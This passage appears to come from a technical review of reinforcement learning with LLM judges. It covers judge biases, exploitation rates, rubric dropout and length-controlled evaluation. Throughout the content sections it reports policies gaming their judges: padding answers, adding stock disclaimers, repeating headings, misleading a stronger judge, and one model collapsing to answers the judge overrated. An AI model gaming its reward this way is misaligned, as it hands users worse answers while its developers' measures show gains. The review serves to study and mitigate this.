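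Translation also returned to its starting level. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in programming and mathematics, but only a third of its gain on a graduate-level science test. None of the roughly 30,000 distillation prompts involved extraction or translation, which suggests that the policy still had these abilities and only needed to relearn the old form of answer. Some other scores fell, including the one for grade-school mathematics in Indian languages, which dropped 4.8 points.

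Moving the parameters further in the direction of judge training lowered the extraction scores even further. This suggests that the losses came from training against the judge rather than from a quirk of one checkpoint.

### Comparing the remedies

Repairing a model afterwards requires a good earlier checkpoint and another training run. Three cheaper measures apply before or during training.

| Remedy | What it controls | What it misses |
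|---|---|---|
| Remove markup before judging | A preference for headings, bullets or bold text | Stock phrases, invented context and extra sentences |
| Check the format with a program | Required tags, fields, numbering and language | Whether optional layout helps the reader |
| Demand terse answers in the prompt | Wrapped answers, if the reward enforces the demand | Questions that need an explanation |

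*Judging the Judges* recommends either making the formatting uniform before judging or telling the judge to ignore it. Uniform formatting is more dependable because it removes the differences that a judge could favour. When the judges had to reason step by step before their verdict, the preference for Markdown fell only from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4.

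Removing markup before judging can make code and tables unreadable. It also prevents the judge from checking whether the policy supplied a table that the user asked for, so prompts that call for code or tables need an exemption. Headings may still become more common even when the judge's input contains none, because rewarding completeness also favors headings if the policy's more complete answers tend to have them.

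Stock headings remain as text when markup is removed, and a judge with a rubric may give credit for a heading that has nothing useful beneath it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a check in which the judge must quote the text that meets each criterion, and the answer loses the credit if the quote is missing, is only a heading, or asks for an answer without giving one. The paper uses this check to regrade answers from finished training runs. It could also be part of the reward, although a quote containing invented context would still pass.

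Rule-based checks suit requirements that a program can verify exactly. *Magistral* (2025) describes Mistral's reasoning models, which have more than 8 billion parameters. In their training, an answer gets a reward of 0 and no further grading if it lacks the reasoning tags or, for mathematics, a boxed result. An answer that passes gets 0.1 and is then graded. For medical question answering, *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) adds penalties for a wrong structure and for text before the reasoning section.

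Such a check has little effect while the policy follows the convention, because a bonus that every answer earns cancels out when advantages are computed. If one answer in a group fails the check and the rest pass with similar scores, that answer gets a strongly negative advantage, which pushes the policy back towards the convention.

The language rule has to match what the user requested, though. When Raj and colleagues rewarded Indian-language answers and trained only on Indian-language prompts, the model began answering English prompts in Indian scripts. They added English prompts with English as the target, and applied the language check to the answer but not to the reasoning. The resulting model, which later served as the teacher, scored 50.4 on extraction in Indian languages, compared with 17.2 for the released version. Several other parts of the training also differed, so the whole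 gain can't be attributed to the language reward.

An instruction in the prompt is the weakest measure if the reward doesn't enforce it. Chang and colleagues asked for concise steps in their how-to prompts, but without a length reward the answers still grew much longer. The wording of the instruction also matters. In Raj and colleagues' tests, the share of answers in the right script rose from 38.4% to 90.5% for prompts that requested Hindi by name, but stayed near zero for prompts that only implied the language.

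The instruction becomes much more useful when the same training run includes both short-answer and open-ended questions. Some prompts can ask for only a name or a date, and a program can compare those replies word for word with the reference while the judge scores the open-ended answers. The policy then loses reward if it adds an explanation to a date that should stand alone. To avoid what happened to Evon's 70:30 mixture, the developer should choose short questions that the policy answers correctly some of the time, and count how many of those questions' groups reach the update.

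## Content: whether higher scores mean better answers

Counting words and headings can show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they have become more accurate or useful. The clearest evidence that a judge reward can improve content comes from mathematics, where a program can check the trained model's answers, so the judge's preferences can't inflate the result.

### A gain that a program can check

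Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained very small models on mathematics problems with a judge that returns a single token. The judge receives a problem and the policy's whole solution, without the correct answer, and has to reply "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the solution is right. The reward comes from the probabilities of those two words:

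$$r = \frac{p(\text{Yes})^{1/\tau}}{p(\text{Yes})^{1/\tau} + p(\text{No})^{1/\tau}}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the reward is 0.8 with $\tau = 1$ and 0.94 with $\tau = 0.5$. Rewards below a threshold become zero. The judge is quick because it writes no reasoning. Qwen3-8B took 49 seconds to judge a set of solutions this way and 360 seconds to mark the same set out of ten with a reference answer. The yes/no method also ranked a correct solution above a wrong one slightly more often (88.0% of pairs against 86.5%).

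A judge that needs no answer key can score solutions to unlabelled problems. Shen and colleagues used about 385,000 grade-school questions written by GPT-4, and the accompanying answers are sometimes wrong. The policy in the table, Galactica-125M, has 125 million parameters and writes its solutions as short Python programs. SVAMP is another set of simple word problems.

| Training | GSM8K solved | SVAMP solved |
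|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.3% | 32.3% |
| Program checks 7,356 labelled questions | 30.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge scores the same questions, without labels | 29.2% | 37.0% |
| Judge scores 385,000 unlabelled questions | 33.1% | 44.7% |
| Program on the labelled questions, judge on the unlabelled | 35.1% | 40.7% |
| Program checks the 385,000 questions against GPT-4's answers | 36.0% | 51.0% |

On identical questions, training with the judge did almost as well on GSM8K as training with a program that had the answer key. Training on the larger unlabelled set then put the judge ahead. The judge alone did worse than an imperfect answer key written by GPT-4. Shen and colleagues say their rewards beat training on GPT-4's answers, but this is true only when they add a third reward from a separately trained scorer, which brings GSM8K to about 40%. A developer whose strongest available model can solve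 the problems may therefore do better by having that model write an answer key once. The comparison favours GPT-4, which is much larger than the judge. When Qwen3-8B supplied the answers itself, without reasoning first, the policy reached only 28.9%.

The method also worked on AIME competition problems, with Qwen3-0.6B as the policy and Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. The starting model solved an average of 12.4% of the problems across the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions. Training on labelled problems left accuracy almost unchanged at 12.3%, training with the judge on a larger unlabelled set raised it to 15.6%, and a mixture weighted 90% towards the judge reached 17.5%. The size of the mixture's advantage is doubtful. Equal weights gave 13.3%, and putting 90% of the weight on the labelled problems gave 16.5%. There is no obvious reason for equal weights to be the worst of the three mixtures, so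 chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the gains. For a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, adding the judge raised GSM8K accuracy by only 1.3 points.

The judge was less dependable when it was the only source of reward. CodeGen-350M collapsed when trained for SVAMP with the judge alone. In the collapsed runs, the model wrote no code or returned a bare number, and the judge scored this above a wrong solution with sensible code. Adding labelled problems, whose answers a program could check, prevented the collapse. Shen and colleagues also tried giving zero reward to any solution shorter than four lines, but sometimes every solution then scored zero and the model learned nothing.

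### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a training judge with stronger judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They did two runs per subject, one with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and one with gpt-oss-120b, and otherwise set up all four runs alike. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded answers from regular checkpoints against the same rubrics. A criterion counted as met only if all three models agreed that it was.

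Mahmoud and colleagues chose the two training judges by comparing several candidates' judgments with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained policy. The table gives percentages of all criteria.

| Judge | Agrees, medicine | Agrees, science | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly credits, science | Wrongly refuses, medicine | Wrongly refuses, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
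| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The weak judges' errors are mostly giving credit that an answer doesn't deserve, and a model can learn to exploit such errors during training. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues also used as a judge, wrongly gives credit on about one in five science criteria.

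Because the panel is made of language models, Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical and science experts on about 3,200 graded criteria per subject. Panel members scored 79 to 81 for agreement with the experts (F1 averaged over passes and fails, where 100 is a perfect match). The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge therefore matched the experts as well as the panel did, and the weak judge was only 4 to 6 points worse. However, the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, and the gap may be wider on answers that a policy has adapted to its judge.

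### The exploitation rate

The reward can rise both because answers improve and because the judge gives credit by mistake. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

Here is how it works for an invented question about the safe dose of a painkiller.

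| Criterion | Weight | Credited 25 steps ago | Credited now | Panel members who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Names an overdose symptom and says when to get help | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Warns that other medicines may contain the same drug | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Advises reading the label | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The new credits have a total weight of 10. The whole panel rejects only the overdose credit, which has a weight of 3, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The warning about other medicines does not count as a mistake because one panel member accepts it, and the advice about the label does not count because it is not new. The definition is cautious, since the rate would be 50% if two rejections were enough.

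With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies did no better. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, the rate in medicine for Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

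Random errors by the judge may explain some of the rise in the rate. At each checkpoint, a judge that errs at random will credit a few criteria that it did not credit at the previous one. Once the policy stops improving, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits, so the rate rises even if the policy has not learned new ways to exploit the judge.

The panel's scores provide a second check. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's scores kept rising. HealthBench scores, which came from neither the training judge nor the panel, followed a similar pattern.

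| HealthBench score | Start | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 0.214 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| Strong judge | 0.214 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain after step 200, but their reported scores show a loss of 19%. The final policy still scored well above the starting model. Training with a weak judge can improve a model before the judge's errors start to undo the gain, so it matters a great deal when training stops.

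### How judges give credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each of 53,447 mistaken credits, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. A criterion for the boiling-point question might read "states that water boils at 100 °C at sea level and explains why it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain".

| Mistake | Share | What the judge might accept |
|---|---|---|
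| Part of the criterion is enough | 36.0% | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level", with no explanation |
| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | A remark that cooking takes longer at altitude |
| A related claim counts as the required one | 29.4% | A general paragraph about air pressure |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but each kind made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, and the shares changed little during training. The most common kind, at 32.9%, involved a criterion with two required parts when the answer supplied only one. Splitting such criteria in two before training looks like a simple precaution, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it.

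### Deciding when to stop without a panel

Sending every checkpoint to three commercial models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The software then computes how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

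$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without, the gap is −0.30. As the policy learns to write, unprompted, the kind of answer it would write if it could see the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

The rubric-prompted answers make a good target because the panel scored them much higher than anything training produced under the weak judge. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions, while the run with GPT-4o-mini never got above 0.38 without the rubric.

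Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training. In the medical runs with policies of three sizes, choosing the checkpoint where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 in the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training reward.

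Longer answers don't explain the result, since length grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing. But the measure only tests whether the policy has learned to meet the rubric's criteria. It cannot detect a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, because the rubric-prompted answers may well have the same fault.

### When the rubric is the problem

The medical run with gpt-oss-120b showed no problems on any measure so far. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the final model's answers with the starting model's on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric.

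The judges working without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had no rubric for the individual question, but their instructions told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer the trained model had learned to write. Without those instructions, the judges' preference for the starting model might have been weaker. No doctors or patients compared the two models' answers.

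The loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to taste. On the scale in the judges' instructions, a 5 means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four, so the drop of 0.85 amounts to a little under one more wrong claim per answer. Over the same period, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. As a policy met more of the criteria that ask for content, its answers to the same prompt tended to contain more false claims, but the *share* of claims that were false hardly changed. The trained model seems to make more claims at about the same reliability, so a patient reading the whole answer would still encounter more errors.

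On HealthBench's prompts, which were not part of the training, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and its answers grew by two thirds instead of nearly tripling.

### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics had too many criteria about what to include and too few about what to avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria met by including something accounted for 90.2% of the weight, and criteria met by avoiding errors or other unwanted content accounted for 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

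| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Good style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
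| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

With weights like these, adding material can raise an answer's score even when some of it is wrong. Suppose an extra paragraph meets a criterion worth 5% of the rubric but contains an error that makes the answer fail every criterion about false statements. The answer gains 5 points and loses 3.6, so its score rises by 1.4. The biggest improvement was in safety disclaimers, a requirement that a model can meet by adding the same sentence about consulting a doctor to every answer.

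The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. For the same prompt, answers from different checkpoints met more presence criteria when they were longer (a correlation of 0.53), while length had no relationship with the absence criteria. Comparing answers to the same prompt controls for prompt difficulty but not for training time, and two quantities that both rise during a run will be correlated whatever the cause. Perhaps gpt-oss-120b is more likely to credit a long answer. Finding out would require training the same model on the same prompts with the weights changed, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work. They also trained each configuration only once.

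### Stronger judges and negative criteria

Using a stronger judge is the remedy with the best evidence. Training with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o-mini reduced the number of mistaken credits. It also reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even the best of the four policies, the science model trained with gpt-oss-120b, won only 37.6% of its comparisons against the model it started from. A stronger judge applies the rubric more accurately, but it can't deduct points for a fault that no criterion covers. Some of Liu and colleagues' policies also learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b.

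The natural response is to add criteria that penalise padding, irrelevance and false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing this but report no results, so whether it works in their setting is unknown. The criteria would need careful weighting because, as with the boiling-point rubric, an empty answer would meet all of them. If they made up half of the rubric, an empty answer would score about 0.50, while at the rates in the table the starting model's answers would average about 0.40 and the trained model's about 0.46. A developer could avoid this by crediting the absence of faults only in answers that meet the main positive criteria.

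Negative criteria are also harder to judge. A judge can tell whether an answer mentions ligament laxity just by reading it, but needs medical knowledge to check that the answer contains no medical errors. If a criterion against false claims were added, a weak judge might mark nearly every answer as meeting it, and the criterion would then hardly affect training.

### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps each rubric's wording but leaves a random 30% or 50% of its criteria out of the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

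The idea is that a policy can't rely on a shortcut that pays only some of the time. On average, though, dropout doesn't weaken the reward for a shortcut relative to anything else. It only makes the reward noisier, and more so when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's verdict on it lies above the group's average, then dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria at random gives the answer's lead a variance of

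$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers are both 6 points ahead, one by 6 on a single criterion and the other by 1 on each of six. When half of the criteria are dropped at random, both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first answer and only 1.2 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might help, not as an established mechanism.

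Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, graded their answers to two other sets of questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores, averaged over training steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
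| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA (science) | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped most where training without it harmed the answers most. Late in the 8-billion-parameter science run without dropout, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit.

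The medical gains are small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues repeated one run, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The table reports a single run for every other configuration. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest policy are more convincing.

Stopping early would have helped more than dropout did. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science policy peaked at 67.5 around step 200, ten points above the late average with dropout. The peaks with dropout were only slightly higher, at 69.4 and 69.8. Dropout is best seen as protection against training too long, which is easy to do when the only available score is still rising.

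Some rubrics state the same requirement several times, and random dropout tends to leave at least one copy in place. If three criteria all reward a step-by-step layout and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so all three would be removed 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject. The 2.8 comes from the later pair of runs for the medical policy that had two runs of each method, and the average difference over both pairs is 0.9.

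Another approach, POW3R, gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. A model trained with Yang and colleagues' slightly simplified version scored 27.0 on the medical test, below the 28.2 scored without any intervention. This may be because answers differ most on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

Dropout cannot add a penalty that the rubric lacks. Both tests also used rubrics, so the results don't show whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the models trained with dropout.

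### Renewing the feedback during training

A fixed judge's errors do more damage as training goes on because the policy keeps changing. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) updated the judge at intervals, using an expert's written feedback on the policy's latest answers. The policy wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Qwen3-8B was both the policy and the training judge, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert.

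Training directly on the expert's marks raised the policy's score by 39 points on a 100-point scale. Ye and Benton treated that gain as the maximum and measured the share of it that each cheaper method achieved.

| How they updated the judge | Expert gradings, compared with direct training | Share of the 39 points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 8% |
| Rewrote its rubric | About 50 times fewer | Up to 35% |
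| Fine-tuned it on a few thousand written gradings | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% |
| Fine-tuned it on tens of thousands | 3 times fewer | 100% |

The 8% figure makes the unchanged judge look better than it is, because Ye and Benton had the expert check progress every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the expert's marks fell. Rewriting the rubric helped once, but later rewrites added little. By then the judge was giving the policy's stories nearly full marks even with the new rubric.

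Fine-tuning worked much better, provided the judge learned from the expert's written reasons. A judge trained on the marks alone, with as much data as in the table's last row, agreed well with the expert after each update, but the policy learned to exploit it within 200 steps every time. Training on written feedback without marks worked as well as training on the same amount of data with full gradings. This is useful for anyone paying human experts, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to score it consistently.

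Recovering 100% means that Claude Opus 4.1 rated the stories as high as possible, which may not make them good. If the expert overrates ornate description, the judge may pick up the same bias. Even when trained on the expert's own marks, the policy eventually wrote stories that were much alike, and Ye and Benton chose by hand where to cut off that run.

The feedback in this experiment came from a model much stronger than the policy. Having the policy or the training judge revise the rubric instead would save money. However, Shan and Shao warn that when a rubric and a policy change together, the criteria can drift from what the developer intended, and each can reinforce the other's mistakes. For instance, a rubric revised to suit the policy's latest answers might start to reward the stock disclaimer in all of them.

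## Measuring the shift and deciding whether training succeeded

To find out whether a higher judge score reflects better answers, a developer has to compare the trained model with its starting model on new prompts, using evidence that was not part of training.

### The evaluation in order

1. Before training, set aside prompts that neither training nor the choice of checkpoint will use. Fix the prompt template, the token limit and the sampling settings.
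2. Generate the starting model's answers to these prompts and save them.
3. After training, generate the new model's answers to the same prompts, and compare the two sets on length and layout.
4. Have a held-out judge, which did not supply the reward, compare each pair of answers in both orders.
5. Check facts with a program or against reference answers.
6. Have people read a random sample of the pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer.

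The sampling settings can change whether training appears to raise or lower accuracy. In a small open experiment, a developer trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K and rewarded answers whose last number was correct. Accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325 when the model picked tokens partly by chance, but fell from 0.460 to 0.320 when it always picked the most probable token. The reversal may be partly noise, since the fall amounts to only seven of 50 problems, and the two tests also scored the answers differently. Still, a developer who changed the settings between the measurements before and after training could have reported either a gain or a loss.

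The held-out judge should come from a different model family than the training judge, because judges tend to favour their own family's answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had three models judge the same answers in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. Mistral Large won 45.5% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when it was the judge, but 28.2% to 32.7% with the other two judges. Self-preference explains only part of the gap, since Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 a higher win rate than the other judges did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order. These results suggest that a win rate means little unless the judge is named, but that rankings depend less on the choice of judge.

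A judge from a different model family may still share the training judge's bias toward length. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures self-preference by regression, found that judges' scores rose with length on every quality it examined. Testing candidate judges on pairs where the longer answer isn't always better can help detect this bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Claude came closest to the ideal, slightly penalizing filler (−0.12) and choosing complete answers over truncated ones 96% of the time.

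Even a good held-out judge can't replace the fact check. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of quality. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* gives an example with Qwen3-4B, trained on three different rewards without length control. GPT-4.1 judged two of the three tests, and a program checked the third, IFBench, which measures whether answers follow precise instructions.

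| Training reward | Creative writing | Hard prompts | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 48.2 | 21.0 | 26.9 |
| Judge with a rubric | 28.9 | 19.1 | 33.1 |
| Judge giving an overall score | 23.5 | 17.1 | 32.9 |

Training with the reward model produced by far the best creative-writing score, but it was also the only run whose IFBench score fell. Someone who looked only at GPT-4.1's verdicts would have picked that run without noticing that the model had become worse at following instructions.

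People are the last check because the judges don't always agree with them. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five models' verdicts with human ones and found a Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both verdicts are equally common, 0.71 means that the model and the person agree on about 86% of cases. The other 14% could all be long answers that people found tiresome, so the disagreements are worth reading first.

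### Length-controlled win rates

If the trained model writes longer answers, its raw win rate mixes any improvement with the judge's taste for length. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often it would win if both answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues built theirs for AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. They fitted a logistic regression to the verdicts:

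$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ measures how much length sways the judge. The tanh makes the effect level off: a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, and a difference of three as 0.995. The last term allows for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other. Setting the length term to zero gives the adjusted rate, where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts:

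$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)\right]$$

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Each table cell gives the win rates (in per cent) with the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts.

| Model | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
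| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 / 2.6 / 2.9 | 4.5 / 5.9 / 6.8 |

The adjustment removed nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from the detailed prompt, but less than half of Claude 2.1's. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07).

A developer can still change a model's length-controlled win rate by changing the length of its answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that follows length requests, varying only the requested length. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A gain of a few points on this measure is therefore weak evidence of better content if length changed too.

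### Style control

The same regression can adjust for layout. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the version that LMSYS, the organisation then running Chatbot Arena, applied to its human votes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\right)$$

Each model has a strength $\beta$, and each style feature $k$ has a weight $w_k$. The features are the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, $z_k$ is $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, put on a common scale, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two answers' values. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap is 0.02 before scaling for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

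| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the scale is in standard deviations, a weight of 0.249 means that one standard deviation of extra length raises the odds of winning by 28%. Adding length to the regression reduces the weight on lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. A developer who adjusts only for layout would mistake this effect of length for an effect of layout.

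With both adjustments, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the features. In a comparison of one trained model with its starting model, $\beta_A - \beta_B$ is a single number, and a few hundred prompts are enough to estimate the effects of only a handful of features.

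### An invented example

Suppose a held-out judge compares the trained model with its starting model on 400 prompts. The numbers here are invented, and for simplicity the length feature is +1 when the trained model's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

| The trained model's answer is | Prompts | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Shorter | 100 | 30 | 30% |
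| Either | 400 | 240 | 60% |

The regression solves $\sigma(\theta + \phi) = 0.70$ and $\sigma(\theta - \phi) = 0.30$, which gives $\theta = 0$ and $\phi = 0.85$. With the length term set to zero, the win rate is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. The trained model won 60% of the comparisons because it usually wrote the longer answer, and the longer answer usually won regardless of which model wrote it.

The adjusted rate is also less certain than the raw rate. Its 95% interval is about 44% to 56%, compared with about 55% to 65% for the raw rate, because it depends heavily on the 100 prompts where the trained model wrote less. If there were only 10 such prompts, the margin would grow to about 17 points either way. If there were none, the data could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does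 not check whether a model has written enough long and short answers for a reliable estimate. This is a serious problem after training with a judge, which can make nearly every answer longer. One remedy is to prompt the trained model for some shorter answers and include them in the regression.

### When adjustment removes a real improvement

The invented table would look the same if the longer answers won because they included a necessary warning or a step that the shorter answers lacked. The adjustment would then remove a real improvement.

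The difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of data. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied a model of comparisons in which every answer $i$ has its own quality $\theta_i$ and a form feature $x_i$, such as 1 for elaborate and 0 for terse. The judge's bias towards elaborate answers is $c$. For answers $a$ and $b$, the verdict depends on

$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)$$

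Adding any number $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from $c$ leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. For example, an elaborate answer with a quality of 1 and an unbiased judge give the same predictions as an elaborate answer with a quality of 0 and a judge whose bias is 1. On 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that the fit was identical whatever bias they assumed, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

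AlpacaEval's regression can produce an estimate only because it gives each model one general advantage rather than giving each answer its own quality. It therefore attributes any remaining link between an answer's length and its success to length. This assumption suits some tasks better than others. When Xu and colleagues made elaboration unrelated to quality, a similar correction helped them recover more of the five best answers, raising the share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five biased judges. The benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and elaboration grew, and the correction began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

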